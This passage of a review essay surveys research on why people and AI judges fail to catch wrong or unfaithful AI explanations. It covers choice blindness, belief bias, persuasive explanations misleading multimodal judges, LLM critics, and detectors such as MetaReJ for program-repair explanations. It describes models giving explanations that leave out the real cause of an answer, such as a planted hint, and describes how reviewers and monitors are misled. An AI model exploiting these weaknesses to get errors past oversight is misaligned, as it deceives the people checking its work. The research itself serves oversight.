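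When a language model copies a hinted answer, it has been influenced by something it doesn't mention. In the face experiment, by contrast, the swap came after the choice, so people were explaining a choice they had never made. In both cases, the account is fluent but doesn't describe the actual cause. Nobody has shown, however, that the same process produces both.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports signs in people's pupils and behaviour that they detected swaps they didn't mention, so the 87% may overstate how often people detected nothing. Studies of AI explanations have the same problem when they record only what people report.

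### More critical of other people's arguments

People are better critics of an argument when they think it is someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. In one problem, a shop sells apples, none of them organic, and participants had to decide what follows about the shop's fruit in general.

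Participants then evaluated what they believed were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one of the arguments was their own. The researchers presented each participant's real answer and argument as another person's, and told the participant that they had originally given a different answer. Among those who didn't notice the trick, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if it was invalid, so they weren't simply being contrary.

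But the trick made participants think both that the argument was someone else's and that it contradicted their own answer. Disagreement alone could have made them more critical, as it seemed to do when Park and colleagues' participants read reasoning that led to an unpopular verdict.

The result suggests that reviewers should be fairly good critics of an argument they see as the AI's. But they may be less critical of one that supports an answer they have already reached, or of a draft they have edited until it feels like their own. Trouche and colleagues did not test either situation.

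### Causes that come easily to mind

When people explain a pattern, they tend to look for the cause in the inherent features of the things involved. Cimpian and Salomon call this the inherence heuristic in a 2014 paper of that name. For example, people asked why girls wear pink may say that pink is a delicate or feminine colour. They are less likely to mention fashion, advertising or the history of children's clothes, although pink became the standard colour for girls only in the twentieth century.

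Cimpian and Salomon propose that people start an explanation with a quick search of memory. The facts that come up first are mostly about what the things being explained are like, because people use those facts most. People then build an explanation from these facts and stop looking if it seems good enough.

A main criticism is that the line between inherent and external features is unclear. Sugar's sweetness seems inherent, but it also depends on human taste buds. If the theory can count almost any easily remembered fact as inherent, it becomes hard to test. People may also simply use whatever they know best, in which case there is no need to propose a special preference for inherent causes. Someone who has studied the history of fashion, for example, might think of advertising first.

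If the heuristic affects reviewers, it would make some shortcuts particularly hard to suspect. A reviewer who wonders why a network diagnosed pneumonia will naturally think of what pneumonia does to a lung. The real cause may be how two hospitals label their X-rays, which is background information about the images rather than a feature of the disease. Such an effect would also fit the railway studies, in which people seemed to judge the danger in the scene instead of the AI. The effect on reviewers is only a hypothesis, because none of those experiments tested the heuristic.

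### What listeners infer from the reasons a speaker chooses

Listeners infer more from an explanation than its literal meaning. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg studied these inferences in *Inference From Explanation* (2022). Suppose a safe opens only when two managers both turn their keys. One manager turns her key every morning, and the other rarely does. If a colleague says the safe opened "because Priya turned her key", listeners will tend to conclude that Priya is the one who rarely turns hers, since mentioning the routine event would have little point.

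If either key alone can open the safe, listeners make the opposite inference. People then tend to cite the usual event, so listeners infer that Priya turns her key every morning. Kirfel and colleagues found that people who knew how the causes combined could infer from an explanation whether the cited cause was normal or unusual. In a second experiment, people who knew whether the cited cause was normal could infer how the causes combined.

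Inferences from what an explanation leaves out depend on the speaker knowing the causes and choosing which ones to mention. If a trusted radiologist says a patient has pneumonia because the lower right lung is cloudy, a colleague can reasonably assume that nothing else on the image was more important. The colleague may also assume that the radiologist considered heart failure and ruled it out.

Readers can be badly misled if they assume that a model's explanation, like a person's, includes the reasons that mattered. The models in Eftekharizadeh's experiment rarely cited the planted opinion as a reason, so its absence from an explanation was very weak evidence that it had not affected the answer. A model can write what looks like a careful selection of reasons without having compared the causes of its answer.

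People are also unreliable about their own reasons, as the face experiment shows, so the difference is one of degree. Inferring something about the world from a model's explanation may be safer than inferring something about the model. Language models learn from text in which people usually mention the unusual cause, so a model's explanation of why a safe opened might well do the same. Kirfel and colleagues studied explanations between people, so their results don't show how far readers make these inferences when the explanation comes from an AI.

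### Human and machine explanations compared directly

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared human and AI explanations in the same kind of task. They first asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, either in writing or by highlighting words. Of the 82 written explanations, 60 just copied or paraphrased the passage, and only six clarified something or contrasted the answer with a tempting wrong one.

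Another 136 people then judged whether answers were right, with the passage in front of them. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. One question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI's answer was "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", which also appears in the passage, but the correct answer was "Khagan". The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, even when people had written them.

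Participants accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers (48%) and rejected 29 of the 544 right ones (5%). The table shows how often they judged the answers correctly. The highlighting and text groups had different questions, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Highlighting: none | 79% |
| Highlighting: the answer only | 72% |
| Highlighting: by people | 72% |
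| Highlighting: by a machine (conservative LRP) | 73% |
| Highlighting: by a machine (integrated gradients) | 81% |
| Text: none | 73% |
| Text: copied or paraphrased from the passage | 68% |
| Text: written by ChatGPT | 68% |
| Text: written by people | 77% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 15 or 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Some of the wrong answers also differed between the human and machine groups, because each explanation had to support its author's error.

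People rated human highlighting as more helpful than machine highlighting. The difference was 1.2 points on a five-point scale when the machine used integrated gradients. But people who found the explanations more helpful tended to do worse at judging the answers (correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Pafla and colleagues conclude that helpful explanations can do harm when they support wrong answers.

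That is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. Someone who spots an error will probably rate the explanation as less helpful, so good checking may cause the low rating rather than the reverse. The AI was also wrong half the time, so anyone who trusted it was bound to do badly. The comparison between groups would be better evidence of harm, and it showed no clear effect.

The study also can't show whether people are more critical of machines, because every participant believed the explanations came from a machine. A test of that would give people identical explanations and vary only the stated author. Pafla and colleagues cite evidence that people often consider predictions fairer and more trustworthy when they are labelled as human rather than AI, but greater trust doesn't necessarily mean that people miss more errors.

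Some researchers suspect that people judge highlighting by whether it marks the words they would have chosen themselves. Psychologists have found a related tendency, called belief bias, to judge an argument by whether its claims are believable instead of whether its logic holds. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) gives two valid arguments as an example. The first is that all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly. The second is the same argument about cats. People more often reject the one about birds.

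González and colleagues then looked for this bias in people's predictions of what an AI would answer. One of their models always picked the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Without explanations, people predicted its answer only 16% of the time and gave the true answer to the question 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after each attempt. When the researchers highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, people predicted its answer 69% of the time with the better of two highlighting methods. Explanations can therefore draw people away from their own beliefs, at least when the model behaves very differently from a person and highlighting makes its rule easy to see.

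### Small changes of wording that mislead people and models

People and language models also make some of the same mistakes when they reason for themselves. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on 433 short, two-choice problems about everyday events. People averaged 71% correct, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, scored 61%.

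Some errors depended on details that should not have mattered. In one problem, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People correctly chose "colder" 79% of the time. When the problem mentioned stew instead of coffee, they did so less than 1% of the time. The models were also sensitive to such changes, and Gemma's results on this set of problems correlated moderately with people's (0.40).

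Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. When people in a second group were later shown the problems they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes. Some of the answers may also be more reasonable than they look. A listener normally assumes that a speaker mentions things for a reason. Stew usually goes on a stove, so a reader may take the sentence about the stove to mean that Ali is heating the stew. This sort of inference serves people well in conversation, but here it leads them to overlook the decisive cue, the word "table".

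Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off components of the models that responded to incidental content, such as whether an object was a painting or a mountain. This made the models' answers less like people's, and the effect was larger than when they switched off components that responded to the relationship being tested, such as north or south. The result is good evidence about why those models' answers resemble people's. The researchers infer that people also rely on matching familiar patterns, but they couldn't run the same experiment on human brains.

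The study measured how similar people's answers are to models' answers, but no one in it checked an explanation. If the similarity extends to checking explanations, reviewers will be worst at catching the mistakes they would have made themselves. For example, someone who thinks the stew gets warmer would see nothing wrong with a model's explanation of why it does. The strongest models in the study shared fewer of people's mistakes, so their remaining errors may be less familiar to reviewers, though not necessarily easier to see.

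## Ways to help reviewers find inconspicuous errors

Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, so no single remedy works in every case. Most remedies also take time or lead reviewers to reject sound explanations.

### Pointing out an unusual input

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with help from a simple model. One version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Some people saw this formula, and others saw only the price it produced.

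The model ignores bedrooms, so it overprices apartments with too many bathrooms. For a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms, it gives 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only its answer, even though they should have been better able to notice the problem. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment's odd layout.

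In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants were asked, in a red message above two such apartments, to take into account the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For both apartments, their estimates were further from the model's price than those of participants who didn't see the message, by about a third of a standard deviation, judging from the test statistics. Among people who saw the message, those who could see the formula no longer did significantly worse than those who couldn't.

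The message may have made people better at spotting a bad price or just more willing to disagree with the model. It appeared only above apartments that the model had overpriced, so the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate. The researchers also invented both apartments, so there was no true price to compare the estimates with. The model's prices were probably too high, though, because it valued a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment at $1.19 million when that apartment had sold for $649,000.

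Someone also has to know which inputs are unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to find them. This could work for an unusual apartment, but not for a hospital tag, because the tag on any single X-ray looks ordinary. A general warning doesn't require finding unusual inputs first, but in Adebayo and colleagues' study it seemed to make people more suspicious of both sound and faulty models.

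### Giving reviewers something to check against

When an explanation leaves out the decisive evidence, reviewers need to get it elsewhere. In Kim and colleagues' study, sources provided it. Comparing features in pairs revealed it for the unit that responded to every word beginning with "sta" except "state". For a program, a correct version of the code can provide it.

For *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues collected 1,756 explanations from three systems that use language models to fix bugs. Each system corrects faulty code and explains what was wrong with it. Two annotators with three to five years of programming experience independently judged each explanation. They had the faulty program, the AI's fix, the developer's own fix, the bug report and the tests that exposed the bug. A third annotator helped settle disagreements.

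Tests alone might not be enough for reviewers to catch a wrong explanation. In one case, a function returned a stored piece of text without checking that the text existed. One system correctly explained that the code needed this check. Another wrongly explained that the function should not have returned the text at all, and its faulty fix still passed every available test. A reviewer who had only that explanation and the test results could easily have approved the fix.

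The annotators judged 1,217 of the explanations incorrect, or 69.3%, and their independent judgements agreed well (a kappa of 0.78). Annotators averaged about three minutes per explanation, or 178 hours in total for two people to judge all of them. That total doesn't seem to include time spent settling disagreements.

The study had no group that worked without the developer's fix, so it can't show how many more errors the fix helped people find. Giving reviewers a correct fix is more useful for auditing a system before people rely on it than for everyday use, because a developer who already has a correct fix doesn't need one from an AI. The 69.3% should not be applied to current systems, since two of the three systems studied used CodeLlama 13B, a small model from 2023, and the third used GPT-4o, from 2024.

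### Checking whether a model contradicts itself

The same researchers built a detector, MetaReJ, that works without the developer's fix. It makes ten altered copies of the faulty program, five with the same bug in differently written code and five that behave differently from the original. The system that wrote the original explanation then explains how to fix each copy and answers whether that new explanation would also fix the original program. It should answer yes for the first five and no for the others. MetaReJ flags the original explanation if more than half of the answers are wrong.

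The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, shows how many of the explanations that MetaReJ passed were still incorrect.

| System | Incorrect before the check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Incorrect among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 87% | 72% | 23% | 1.3 | 72% |
| ReInFix | 57% | 50% | 9% | 1.3 | 42% |
| MORepair | 71% | 70% | 28% | 1.1 | 50% |

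MetaReJ is clearly better than chance, and much better than the existing detectors the researchers compared it with. But if a developer read only the explanations it passed, about half of them would still be wrong. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was between 88% and 96%. Those figures overstate how well it works, because flagging every one of ThinkRepair's explanations would have given 87%.

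MetaReJ's true performance may be a little lower, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same explanations. The choice of altered copies also matters. When the researchers picked copies at random instead of choosing a varied set, MetaReJ did little better than chance on ThinkRepair's explanations.

The check uses roughly 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per explanation, which cost much less than six minutes of an expert's time. Its main weakness is that a system can be consistently wrong. The check most often missed errors because the system's outputs kept supporting the same mistaken reasoning.

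### Predicting the model's answer to a changed question

A reviewer can also look for unmentioned causes by predicting how the model will answer a slightly different question and then testing the prediction. In the algebra example, the model answered correctly only when it had a hint, but someone who had read its derivation would probably expect the same answer without the hint. If the model gave a different answer, the reviewer would have some reason to think the derivation had left something out. However, the reviewer would have to think of removing the hint and run the model several times.

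In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. The volunteers then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. So the explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate. Some of both increases may have come from thinking about the same question a second time, because the explanation always came second.

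The benefit depended on how the follow-up differed from the original question. When it added relevant facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it reversed one of the original question's assumptions, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Some explanations turned correct predictions into wrong ones. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and got the follow-up wrong. Hong and Roth describe explanations like this as persuasive but not diagnostic. The overall gain doesn't show how often such explanations did harm, since 15 more correct predictions could mean 15 improvements and no losses, or 60 improvements and 45 losses.

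AI evaluators benefited far more from the explanations than people did. Explanations from three models raised average accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger evaluator and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the AI evaluator made the same prediction as the human participant only about 60% of the time. A developer who used AI evaluators instead of people would therefore greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

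People can predict a model well and still miss its errors. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. But people who could see how a model worked were more inclined to accept its inflated price for the apartment with three bathrooms.

Hong and Roth used predictions to measure how useful explanations are, but did not ask people to judge whether an explanation was wrong. To test the remedy, researchers would show people the model's real answer after each prediction, then ask whether the explanation had left something out. They would need to include faithful explanations as well as unfaithful ones, because people would sometimes predict wrongly even from a faithful explanation.

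### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who barely read an explanation might pay more attention if they had to think about the case first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of encouraging this, with 199 people in the analysis. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

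The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, always because it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The decisive cue was therefore that this ingredient was visible in the photograph but missing from the AI's list.

In one design, people made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion; in another, they had to click a button to see it; and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table compares the average for these three designs with the average for two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation at once.

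| | Shown at once | Designed to make people think | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the AI's mistake when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

People followed fewer wrong suggestions when the design made them think, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must also have rejected more correct suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%.

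If we count ignoring the AI's choice as flagging it, people became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more suspicious in general (the criterion fell from about 0.5 to 0.2). These values are rough because they come from group averages. They also combine the three designs, so we can't tell from them how much of the benefit came from deciding first.

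Spillner and colleagues note that participants liked these designs less than the ordinary ones. They also cite two other studies that tested having people decide first. Green and Chen found in 2019 that it improved the performance of people working with an AI. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that it made people less likely to agree with the AI, which could mean better judgement or just more suspicion.

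Reviewers might also do better if they make their own predictions first, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. This may have helped in their third apartment experiment, where people estimated every price before they learned anything about the model. Seeing the model's formula then no longer made them more likely to accept inflated prices. But everyone in that experiment estimated first, and it differed from the earlier ones in other ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of doing so.

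Deciding before seeing the AI's answer probably does little to help reviewers notice a wrong explanation for a right answer, because people spend less time on a case once the AI has agreed with them. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people changed their answer only 0.68% of the time after the AI agreed. Deciding first may protect people's own answers more than it helps them find faults in the AI's, as seemed to happen with the teachers in Dong and colleagues' study.

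### Criticism written by another model

An AI critic could suggest faults of any kind, including a missing step the reviewer would not have thought of. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the criticism found flaws they would otherwise have missed.

McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their AI critics caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so human reviewers can still help by filtering out some of the critic's false alarms.

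Later models still raise many false alarms, as Park and colleagues found when they used a prompt targeting omissions. In Nguyen Tung and colleagues' method, the system that writes the new explanations also judges whether they apply to the original program. When they gave the judging to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, the detection rate changed by between −2 and +9 percentage points, but the false-alarm rate rose from 9–28% to 20–40%. This may be partly because their method works by detecting when a system contradicts itself, which an outside judge can't do in the same way.

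An explanation can also mislead the critic that is supposed to check it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 AI models from five families judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. Each model judged the same 96 wrong and 84 right answers, with and without an explanation, and always had the image that could settle the question.

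| Shown with the answer | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning text | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

On average, a plain justification was as misleading as an argument written to persuade. When the models saw any of these explanations, they rejected fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Their average d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which could be due to chance. Their criterion for rejecting an answer rose by 0.39 to 0.45, meaning they needed more suspicion to reject one. Average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so it doesn't reflect most of this change.

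The models responded to the content of the explanations, not just to extra text. Vague filler that could have accompanied any answer made them slightly more likely to reject the answer. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 models much more likely to reject the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

The difficulty of the questions explains only part of the problem. On a separate set of easy questions, the models answered 93% correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations still made them reject wrong answers less often (77% of the time, down from 84%).

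Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions in the main test. Gemini rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. Its criterion moved by about the same small amount with the filler as with a real explanation, so the explanation's content seems to have had little influence. Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 34.4% and 39.3% with one, and its d′ rose by 0.22 to 0.50. But its d′ also rose by 0.29 with the filler, so the content of the explanations may not have helped it much. Luna did become more accepting in a separate test with questions about objects in photographs.

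In that separate test, the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in each answer. On average, reviewers rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw a plain justification, and 50.3% when they saw a justification and a box. Highlighting can help or mislead reviewers, depending on what it marks. The message in the apartment experiment drew attention to a reason to doubt the model, whereas the box drew attention to the object the answer named, even when the answer was wrong.

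Cai and colleagues tried five changes to the models' instructions. Telling the models to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves before judging, worked best. These changes raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13%, respectively, compared with the explanations alone. It is harder to judge how many more right answers the models rejected, because the researchers compared the acceptance of right answers with the condition that had no explanation, where acceptance was lower than with explanations alone. The effects also varied widely across models. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1.0.

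The models in this study judged answers, not explanations, and no human reviewer used their verdicts. A developer could avoid the problem by having the critic judge each answer before it sees the explanation. Going by the averages in the table, that critic would reject more wrong answers but also almost twice as many right ones. It also couldn't catch a wrong explanation for a right answer, because it wouldn't have read the explanation.
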